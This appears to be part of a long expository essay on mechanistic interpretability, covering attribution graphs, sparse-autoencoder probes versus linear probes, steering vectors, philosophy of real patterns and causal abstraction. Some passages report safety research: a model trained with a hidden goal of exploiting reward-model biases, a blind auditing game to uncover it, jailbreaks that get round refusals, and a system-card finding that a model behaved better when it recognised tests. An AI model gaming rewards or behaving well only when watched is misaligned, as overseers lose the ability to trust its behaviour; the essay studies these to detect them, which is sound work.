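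Ameisen's team compared graphs with measured effects more widely and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first latent from the real model. When they made the same edit in the real model and the corrected replacement, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew substantially in later layers. The graphs are therefore a better guide to effects in nearby layers than in distant ones.

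### Where the graphs fail

Error nodes have no incoming connections, so nobody can trace the computation behind them. One measure of how much this limits a graph is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes. If all the influence passes through one latent, and 40 per cent of that latent's input comes from error nodes, the score is 0.6. A representative graph scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 when the researchers used a separate transcoder for each layer.

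On some prompts, error nodes hide nearly all of the model's computation. For example, Haiku refused a request to write password-stealing software, even though odd capitals and misspellings disguised the wording. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

Another gap is that the method takes attention as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. The important step seems to have been the choice of which token to attend to.

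Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The estimate depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying, so it isn't an accuracy rate.

Latents also tend to be narrower than the explanation requires. Ameisen's team collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve. In the Dallas graph, one of the Texas latents responds to law and government in Texas, though only the Texas part matters for that prompt. Researchers can work around this by grouping latents by hand. The explanation of a single answer then depends on someone choosing sensible groups, but doesn't require the latents to be atomic.

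### Predicting with latents and with plain probes

If latents correspond to the model's own concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need fewer examples than an ordinary probe and pick up fewer accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline appeared on the front page. They used the activation vector at the last token of each text, mainly from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the raw activation vectors, including an ordinary linear probe.

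They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. To avoid favouring whichever side had more methods to try, they imagined a practitioner who picks the method that does best on a validation set and then applies it to unseen examples. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner would choose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC would be slightly lower than if latents were not an option. Latents also gave no average improvement when examples were scarce or mostly of one kind, and they did not beat the ordinary probe when some training labels were wrong.

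They also often performed worse on new kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was broader than what it detected.

Lewis Smith (the critic of the strong feature hypothesis), Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for a task closer to AI safety. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests, including ones with jailbreaks, which are wordings that get round a model's refusals. They also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a harmful passage. For the hardest test, they used datasets and jailbreaks different from those in training.

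An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on requests like those in its training set and about 0.999 on the new ones. No single latent fit the training data well. Around 20 latents together did, but they performed clearly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstructions lost information that mattered mainly for new kinds of request. A linear probe trained on these reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower than a normal probe on familiar kinds of request, but 0.048 lower on the new ones.

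Smith's team suggest other possible causes, such as that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or that the autoencoder may have failed to learn those concepts cleanly. They also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task. The results are better evidence about how useful current autoencoders are than about how the network represents harmful intent. The linear probe is itself a direction, so the information was present in linear form. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

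In Kantamneni's tests, latents at the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised the share to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use every token. In a post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team say they repeatedly found promising results for autoencoders that disappeared when they tried a stronger alternative.

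The most interesting success involved CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to fire on ungrammatical text, but it often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences where it did so looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni's team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote more often than a classifier using 128 latents, which matched it much more often than the ordinary probe.

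A plausible explanation is that the probe had partly learned to reproduce the faulty labels, whereas the latent's direction didn't come from them. But all three classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole set, so the latent must have done somewhat worse on the sentences with correct labels. It was more useful as a check on the probe than as a replacement for it.

### Steering compared with simpler methods

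The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that turning up a latent can change a model's answers, but not that this is the best way to do so. A benchmark by Wu and colleagues, described in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), compared this method with others. Wu's team asked a model questions such as "where should I visit today?" and tried to make it bring up a chosen concept. Another language model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Turning up the latent that best predicted the concept worked less well than fine-tuning the model or asking it to mention the concept.

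Prompting works well partly because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. The choice of latent may also have put autoencoders at a disadvantage, since the best direction for detecting a concept isn't always the best for producing it.

Results for removing knowledge or abilities are mixed, as two examples cited by Kantamneni and colleagues show. Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget information about biological weapons by holding related latents at fixed values, but this was less effective than existing methods. Karvonen and colleagues switched off latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. This worked better than the alternatives when labelled examples were scarce.

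Steering doesn't require an autoencoder. Braun studied vectors that come directly from pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't:

v = average of (a₊ − a₋)

Here a₊ and a₋ are the activation vectors for the two answers. Suppose two pairs have differences of (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their average, (1, 1), is 45 degrees away from both, so it fits neither pair well. If the differences were (2, 0) and (2, 0.2), their average would point in nearly the same direction as both. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions, and also when the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along v.

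A steering vector's average effect can hide failures on individual inputs. If a vector raises the probability of a behaviour by 20 percentage points on 80 inputs and lowers it by 10 points on another 20, the average is a rise of 14 points, even though steering has the wrong effect on one input in five. Braun reviews earlier work which found that the effects of real vectors were inconsistent across inputs, and on some inputs were the opposite of what was intended. Strong steering can also make the text worse.

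Braun then made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall, and tended to work well for the same behaviours. As with refusal, a direction that steers a behaviour need not be the model's only representation of it, but control only requires that the model respond in the right way.

Steering with latents can also test an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, latents for possible final words of the second line are often active before that line begins. When the researchers activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. The experiment is useful mainly as evidence that the model plans the ending in advance, since anyone who only wanted a line ending in "green"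 could ask for one.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and Movva's team argue that autoencoders are best at finding out which concept matters, for instance what makes people click on a headline. They think the comparisons with probes and prompts miss this, because in those tests the researcher chooses a concept and needs a way to detect or produce it. The concept an autoencoder finds can be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as nobody knew beforehand that it mattered. Three of the team, Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, later proposed the theory of atomic features, but this argument doesn't depend on that theory.

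Movva and colleagues used autoencoders to study news headlines and speeches in the US Congress. The autoencoder turns each text into a list of latent strengths, and they look for latents that predict clicks or the speaker's party. A language model then reads texts that activate a chosen latent and describes what they have in common. The description is a hypothesis that needs checking on new data. If 10,000 latents had no connection with clicks, about 500 would still pass a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate.

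The probing studies made discoveries of this kind about their own data. Smith's team noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and found that only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni's team found a punctuation latent that could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT examples were more likely to end in a full stop. Removing such flaws also improves ordinary probes, so some of the linear probe's success in the DeepMind study came from fixing a problem that latents had helped to uncover.

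Kantamneni's team then showed that an ordinary probe could reveal the same flaw as their latent. When they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. This weakens the case for autoencoders, but reproducing a discovery is easier than making it. Smith's team weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone. Latents are also practical for exploration because many already have descriptions online, and a list of latents can separate patterns that a probe would combine into one score.

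Attribution graphs can reveal unexpected steps inside a model. Lindsey's team found that a latent Haiku uses to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in lists of academic references. In one list, the model had to predict the publication year for volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the team replaced the latent with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Few people would have thought to train a probe for this. The team report that many of their findings surprised them, though they hadn't recorded their expectations in advance.

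Searching a model for a planted flaw is a more relevant test for safety. Lindsey's team studied a model with a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. One of these biases favored chocolate in recipes, and the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Latents related to reward-model biases were active in every conversation with the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. In the graph, these latents had only a weak influence on the word "chocolate", but suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

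The team already knew about this goal. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind search in which four teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model that had a similar goal, and three succeeded. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the latents contributed. Searching by meaning, which needs no autoencoder, was also a good alternative to the latents.

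Developers have begun to use such methods before releasing models. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described suppressing internal representations related to fake or suspicious situations. The model then produced fewer remarks that it might be in a test, and in some cases it behaved worse. This suggests that its good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising them, a dependence that is hard to establish from its answers alone.

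Most of these results fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts, but the distinction describes two stages of an investigation better than two kinds of concept. Once someone has discovered that a concept matters, a plain probe may be the better way to monitor it. It is harder to judge whether latents are the best tool for discovering concepts, because there is usually no list of right answers to score a search against. A fairer test would be to give similar teams different tools and the same amount of time to find a planted flaw, because the right answer is then known.

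### What each use requires

These uses place different demands on features:

| Use | What the features must do |
|---|---|
| Detect a known property | Keep tracking the property when the kind of text changes |
| Change a behaviour | Produce the intended effect reliably, without serious side effects |
| Suggest a hypothesis | Lead to an idea that survives an independent test |
| Explain one answer | Match the results of interventions, with little influence from error nodes |
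| Show that a mechanism is absent | Include everything that could be part of the mechanism |

Detection requires only a feature that correlates stably with the property being detected, even if the network doesn't use that feature. Steering and the Dallas explanation also require that interventions on the features change the model's output. None of these successes required an atomic feature. Atomic features would be more valuable for explanations that cover many prompts. At present, different latents may contribute each time the model outputs "during", which makes it hard to tell whether the same mechanism is responsible.

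Only the last use needs a complete list of features. Absorption can cause a latent for deception to miss some cases. The latent can still lead researchers to examples of deception, but its failure to fire doesn't show that a model is honest. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

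Lindsey's team warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing should reassure us only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a dangerous mechanism and that a search finds a quarter of these mechanisms, with no false alarms. A search that finds nothing then lowers the probability of danger only from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent. If the search found 99 per cent of the mechanisms, the probability would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

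## Can features be real without being fundamental?

Most sciences explain things with units that are neither indivisible nor complete, so the failure to find atomic features may matter less than it seems. The argument has four steps:

1. Established sciences explain things with units that have parts and don't account for everything.
2. Such a unit is real if it supports prediction and intervention over a known range of conditions.
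3. Some linear features support prediction and intervention in this way.
4. Those features are therefore real, even if they break down into other features or leave part of the network's activity unexplained.

Someone who believes in atomic features could accept all of this and still hope to find a more fundamental set of features. The argument is a reply to sceptics who conclude from feature splitting, absorption and reconstruction error that features are only a convenient way of talking.

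### Patterns in noise

The best-known defence of the idea that predictive success makes a unit real comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs exist if neuroscientists never find a separate brain structure for each one. He began with a simpler case, a picture of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars. A computer then randomly gives some dots the wrong colour.

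Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and then listing the exceptions often takes fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The table gives the minimum average number of bits needed to record the exceptions. Describing the bars adds a few dozen more.

| Chance that a dot has the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions |
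|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50 per cent the bars have disappeared, and mentioning them only makes the description longer.

Two people can find different real patterns in the same dots. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones assumes the pattern is simple bars and accepts many errors, while Brown has found some order in those errors and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown's rule takes more work to apply, so Jones can place more bets, and both get rich. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has the true pattern. By the same reasoning, a small dictionary with broad features and a larger one with narrow features could both describe real patterns in a network, and so could the lists of animals and attributes.

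Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. With two it stays as it is, with three it turns on, and otherwise it turns off. A group of five cells called a glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. To find out where a glider will be after 400 steps, we can apply the rule to every cell 400 times, or we can move the glider 100 cells along the diagonal. The shortcut fails if the glider runs into something. Gliders aren't part of the rule and consist only of cells turning on and off, but anyone who ignored them would miss an easy and reliable way to predict the grid.

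Compression alone is too weak a test of whether a feature is real. If activation vectors lie along a curve, the curve makes them easier to describe even if the network never uses it, and autoencoders find compressible patterns even in networks with random weights. The philosopher James McAllister raised this problem for a related theory in 1997. Data contain many patterns but the world presumably contains far fewer phenomena, so we need some way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon.

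Dennett argues that a pattern that supports predictions also gives us something to manipulate. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour or lettering affects the crowd less than changing what it means to passers-by. Meaning is therefore the right variable for explaining the crowd, even though every sign is only paint. Disc ownership is a similar variable in Othello-GPT, because adding the "mine" direction reliably changes which moves the network predicts, even if that direction can be broken into smaller parts.

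The range over which a feature works is harder to determine. In Othello, we can test every square at every stage of the game, but in language models, researchers often discover the limits by accident, as with the "living room" latent that didn't fire on French text.

### Where the peaks are

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, had earlier proposed an account of where useful units should occur. He suggested that if we plotted the regularity and predictability of things against their size, the graph would peak at sizes such as those of atoms, molecules, cells and organisms. He took these peaks to be nature's levels of organisation. An arbitrary cube of tissue is as much a part of the world as a cell, but we can say very little about such cubes in general.

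The best unit also depends on the task. In an example Dennett takes from Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird has to track insects one at a time, while an anteater only needs to know where ants are plentiful.

Dictionaries of features might have a peak of this kind too. In both models that Peng and colleagues tested, directions from the dictionary with 4,096 latents were more likely to reappear in every larger dictionary than directions from those with 512 or 32,768. This is only a hint, because the result measures stability instead of predictive power, and directions from smaller dictionaries had to reappear in more dictionaries to count. A better graph would show how well the features predict the effects of interventions at each dictionary size.

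### Cells

Cells are real without being fundamental. They contain organelles, proteins and DNA, and they don't make up the whole body, since the mineral in bone and the liquid in blood lie outside them. Yet a doctor can diagnose anaemia by counting red blood cells and treat it with a transfusion, without tracking individual molecules. But cells alone can't explain sickle-cell anaemia, which is caused by a change to one amino acid in the haemoglobin molecule.

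Chris Olah and colleagues compared features with cells in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay that helped establish the study of features and circuits. They recalled three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, that cells are the basic units of living things and that each cell is both a distinct object and a building block. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong. Olah's team then made three speculative claims of their own, including that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They thought such claims were worth stating boldly even if one turned out to be as wrong as Schwann's claim about crystals.

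The history of cells supports a weaker claim than theirs. Biologists kept using cells after finding smaller structures inside them, so a unit can organise a science without being fundamental. But biologists have also abandoned many proposed units, and features could be abandoned too.

One objection, from an online discussion of this comparison, is that cells, unlike features, reproduce themselves. If a little penicillium mould lands on food, it turns the food into more penicillium. This ability is why cells matter so much more than other things of the same size, and most small structures in an organism lack it.

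Features don't reproduce as cells do, but neither do gliders, so the objection doesn't show that features are unreal. It removes one reason for expecting them to be natural units. A cell also maintains a membrane that separates it from its surroundings, so biologists rarely have to decide where one cell ends and the next begins. No such boundary separates "begins with S" from "short", so the sparsity penalty can move part of one into the other. Training strengthens a direction that helps the network predict text, but it could equally strengthen a combination of directions or a curve.

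### Does nature come in levels?

Some philosophers doubt that even biology has levels in the required sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) describes Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam's influential 1958 "layer-cake" account, which has six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. On this account, everything at one level consists of things from the level just below, and each level has its own science. Blood is a counterexample, because biologists class it as a tissue but some of its parts, such as water and vitamins, are molecules that don't belong to any cell. Cognitive neuroscience doesn't fit either, because it studies several levels at once.

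Angela Potochnik and Brian McGill argued in 2012 that such problems undermine many conclusions people draw from levels. They recommended that ecologists think in terms of scale, asking over what distances and times a process operates without first assigning it to a level. This criticism is a reason to doubt that neurons, features and circuits form a neat hierarchy. It is a weaker objection to the claim that particular features are real, because that claim only requires each feature to be useful over some range.

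A more modest account of levels survives the criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers of neuroscience now define levels only within a given mechanism, with the mechanism at the higher level and its working parts at the lower. Two things can be at different levels in one mechanism without having a fixed order elsewhere. This account suits a network in which one circuit reads an "elephant" feature and another reads a "size" feature. Each feature is a working part of its own circuit, and we don't have to decide which is more basic for the network as a whole.

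Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, raises a different worry in *Artifacts and Levels of Abstraction* (2022). She argues that neuroscientists took the idea of a separate computational level from designed machines, above all digital computers. A programmer can ignore the exact voltages in a chip because engineers made small differences in voltage irrelevant. Nobody did this for the brain, so the details a neuroscientist leaves out may matter.

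Neural networks are an awkward case for this objection because engineers designed only part of them. Engineers deliberately separated a chip's voltages from the network's arithmetic, and we can rely on that separation. Any separation between the arithmetic and the features came from training. One possible reply, from Dennett's essay, is that a process of selection can arrive at the same good designs as an engineer. There is a little evidence of this in networks. Gupta and colleagues found that small changes near each day on the weekday circle hardly affect the output, much as small changes in voltage don't affect a chip. But they couldn't fully explain the effect, and nobody has shown that most features have it.

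### Fluids, holes and temperature

Physics provides stricter examples. The main one in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) is a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. It contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and listing their positions and velocities takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Fluid dynamics replaces the list with a few quantities, such as density, pressure and temperature, that vary smoothly from place to place. Wallace argues that the fluid is a pattern in the atoms' behaviour, and that it is real because theories that include it explain and predict so much.

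In the clearest derivations he knows, the fluid corresponds to some of the lowest-frequency Fourier modes of the atoms' distribution, so he rejects the simpler idea that it is just all the atoms taken together. A Fourier mode is a regular wave across the box, and a dot product with that wave measures how much of it the distribution contains. So the physicist also represents a huge list of numbers by its components along a few directions and discards the rest.

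This works because the chosen components form a nearly closed system. Physicists can calculate the fluid's density a moment later from its present density, velocity and temperature, without looking at the atoms again. Features in language models are much further from forming a closed system. The error nodes in attribution graphs show that the features at one layer don't fully determine the features at the next.

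Holes in a semiconductor are an even closer parallel, because a hole is a unit that consists entirely of what other things do. In a full band of electron states, the electrons' movements cancel out and the total current is zero. Suppose we remove one electron with charge −e and velocity v. The current that remains is

0 − (−e)v = +ev

which is the current of a single positive charge moving at velocity v. Physicists call this missing electron a hole and treat it as a particle with its own charge and mass. A particle of this kind, which exists only as collective behaviour in a material, is a quasiparticle. A cubic centimetre of silicon has about 2 × 10²³ outer electrons but might have only 10¹⁶ holes, so following the holes means keeping track of one thing for every 20 million electrons.

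We can use holes to predict and control how a semiconductor behaves. A magnetic field pushes moving charges to one side of a material, and in silicon with many holes the resulting voltage has the sign we would expect for positive charges. Engineers control the number of holes by adding impurities, and transistors depend on this. Yet no hole can leave the crystal, and a complete list of the electrons' states would already include everything about the holes. We can also work out the theory's limits from its assumptions. The usual formula for a hole's mass assumes an energy near the top of the band, so it becomes inaccurate in very strong electric fields.

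Temperature shows how precise such limits can be. In a simple gas, it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms. If N atoms exchange energy with surroundings at a fixed temperature, their total energy fluctuates around its average by a typical fraction of

√(2 / 3N)

For 10²⁴ atoms, the fluctuation in energy is less than one part in a trillion. For 100 atoms it is about 8 per cent, and for a single atom it is 82 per cent, so we can infer little about that atom's energy from the temperature. The formula for these fluctuations follows from the behaviour of the atoms, so nobody has to find them by trial and error.

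Interpretability researchers mostly have not derived their units from the lower level or estimated the error from using them. One exception is at a language model's last layer, where linear log-odds can be derived. But for a latent in the middle of a model, researchers can only measure the error on a sample of text and hope that other text is similar. Gao's formula for reconstruction error is a curve fitted to such measurements, so it can't be used to predict which inputs will be reconstructed badly.

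The lack of a derivation doesn't prove that features are unreal, since biologists used cells successfully long before anyone could explain them chemically. Wallace himself warns that philosophers have caused much confusion by treating physics as the model for every science. He also points out that scientists who call a useful pattern real do nothing different from those who use it without the label. If so, much of the dispute over whether features are real has no practical consequences, though it does matter how accurate a feature is and over what range.

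### Two ways to simplify a network

The comparisons with biology and physics can also suggest different research programmes. A 2025 essay, *Interpretability through two lenses*, describes the study of features and circuits as biological, because researchers take a model apart and catalogue what they find. The essay credits this work with locating bugs and sources of hallucination, but criticises it for adding complexity. The extra networks that researchers attach to the model produce millions of features, which can combine into an astronomical number of circuits.

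It recommends looking instead for a few simple laws that hold across models, like those thermodynamics found for gases. As early evidence, it cites findings that different networks follow similar paths during training and that a linear map can often align the representations in one network with those in another. The hope is to find a general principle, like the second law of thermodynamics, that would guide research on language models without giving precise predictions.

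A reader of the essay replied that a quantity like temperature would be too coarse for AI safety, because a single rhyming sentence can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards without noticeably changing an average over millions of weights. The reader also proposed that a variable is valuable only if we can steer it easily and predictably. This seems right if the goal is to prevent a particular harmful answer. It is less convincing if the goal is to predict whether larger models will suddenly gain new abilities, since a good prediction would be valuable even if nobody could change the outcome. The proposed laws also lack, so far, the derivations that make thermodynamics so reliable, so the essay is mainly evidence of what physicists hope to find.

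### Testing an algorithm against a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical definition of a higher-level description. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, called the base, but replace one internal quantity with the value it has on another input, called the source. We then make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

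Suppose, for example, that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = a + b + c

h₂ = a + b − c

and its output is h₁. We suspect that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Neither neuron equals S, but we can write the hidden vector as

(h₁, h₂) = S(1, 1) + c(1, −1)

so S lies along the direction (1, 1). Let the base be (1, 2, 3), which gives the hidden vector (6, 0), and let the source be (4, 5, 7), which gives (16, 2). If we take S from the source and c from the base, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12.

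| What we copy from the source | New hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (16, 0) | 16 |
| Second neuron | (6, 2) | 6 |
| Amount of (1, 1) | (12, 6) | 12 |

Only copying along the direction gives the right answer, and in this network it does so for every base and source.

The test can also reject an algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm stores T = b + c in the hidden layer and then adds a. With T copied from the source, this algorithm returns 13 for the base (1, 2, 3) and 14 for the base (2, 1, 3). But those two bases give the same hidden vector, (6, 0), so no edit to this layer could make the network return both answers.

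Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to judge whether two pairs of shapes are both matching or both mismatched. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Three possible shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, and so 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each pair. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them. In a trained network, nobody knows the right directions in advance, so Geiger's team use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation vectors that makes the interchange interventions succeed as often as possible.

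Causal abstraction also helps explain why a broad unit can be better than a narrow one. Geiger's team discuss the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson caused the peck would be misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. A good high-level variable merges values when the differences between them don't affect the outcome. In the same way, a latent for law in Texas is too narrow to explain why Haiku answers "Austin". The whole group of Texas latents is a better cause, and splitting it into smaller features would make this explanation worse.

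### How good is a level?

Exact agreement is rare outside hand-built networks, so Geiger's team also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses which interventions to test, how often each occurs, how to measure the distance between the two results, and how to summarise the distances, for example by averaging them.

One of their examples is an adding machine that works only with multiples of ten. We compare it with ordinary addition by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. For 37 + 25, the real sum is 62, which rounds down to 60, but the machine adds 30 and 20 to get 50. It is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so if all pairs are equally common, the average error is 4.5.

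The same calculation shows when the machine can be trusted. If every number ends in a digit from 0 to 4, the last digits always add up to less than 10, and the machine makes no errors. Physicists can make this kind of statement about temperature, and we would like to be able to make it about features.

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A score of 90 per cent could mean that the algorithm is occasionally wrong on every kind of input, or that it is right on most inputs but fails on one kind. The score also depends on which interventions the researcher chose, so it is informative only alongside a description of them.

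### If any map is allowed

A simple linear map was enough to find S in the addition example. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as we like, provided it is reversible, we can match almost any network perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same answers on the task. We therefore learn nothing about how the network works when an algorithm passes this unrestricted test.

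The proof needs several conditions:

- It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for texts.
- No two inputs may give the same activation vector at any layer.
- Every possible output must be reachable from some activation vector at each layer.
- The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network must solve the task.

The theorem doesn't apply to our addition network because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) share a hidden vector. This exception probably doesn't cover real language models, because Sutter's team proved that transformers with random weights almost always give different inputs different vectors, if we ignore rounding.

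The map can succeed by working like a lookup table. Since every input has its own vector, the map can identify the input and label the vector with the values the algorithm would compute. An interchange intervention then usually produces a combination of labels that no real input has. The map can send that combination back to any activation vector, including one that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. In that case the map implements the algorithm, and the network only converts the vector into an output.

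Sutter's team showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task. But with a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy before training, when their weights were still random.

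Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the largest model, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task and came close to a perfect match only late in training. The most powerful non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at about 3,000 steps. In a separate test on a small network that compared pairs of vectors, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, and this difference disappeared with non-linear maps. A researcher who used only linear maps would have concluded that the variables were harder to find in the third layer.

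Linearity is a claim about networks, but these results suggest that it also serves as a limit on which maps researchers can use. Without that limit, an intervention test may show only how flexible the map is. This makes it hard to use such tests as evidence that features are linear, because the tests are informative only if we have already restricted the map. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to read the close match between linear maps and the model's performance as support for linear representations, but they admitted that they couldn't justify this formally.

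### Replies to the result

One reply is that the perfect maps are overfitted. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter's team trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A map that captured the network's own variable for the order of names should have stayed accurate. But in their main experiments, the maps did work on test examples that weren't in the training data, so an ordinary test set isn't enough. The test examples have to differ from the training examples in a way that the supposed algorithm ignores.

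Another reply is to count the map's complexity against it. Dennett's essay discusses a similar trick, in which someone could claim to compress a picture of 900 dots into a single letter by naming the picture "F". To be fair, the naming system has to cover every possible picture, and the names then need 900 bits on average, so nothing is saved. An unrestricted map similarly hides the length of the description in the key. But nobody has an agreed way to measure a map's complexity or to decide how much accuracy is needed to justify it. Researchers had the same argument about probes for years without settling it.

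Besides being convenient, linear maps find quantities that the next layer can use directly, while a deep non-linear map may find quantities that the rest of the network cannot extract. This supports linearity as a starting point but not as a rule, because the small recurrent networks that store sequences by length use a non-linear code that a linear map would miss. Sutter's team recommend choosing the map case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features.

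Even linear maps need checking. In the Pythia experiments, some linear maps scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from the map.

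## What would make a feature a true one?

Researchers who argue about whether features are real often mean different things by the word. At least five definitions are in use:

- A property of the input. Elhage and colleagues mostly write about "features of the input", such as the colour red in a picture. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), features are functions that recognise such properties.
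- A property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. Elhage's team suggested this tentatively.
- A unit with a predictable effect. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curve, whose activity both predicts a concept and influences how the concept appears in the model's behaviour.
- A variable of the algorithm that the network runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare such variables to subatomic particles, which nobody can see directly and physicists have to infer.
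- An element of the shortest adequate description of the activation vectors. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose between dictionaries on this basis.

Theorists can often ignore the choice because they supply the features themselves, as in toy networks that receive five artificial numbers as input. In a trained language model, the choice affects what researchers find and what they can claim about it.

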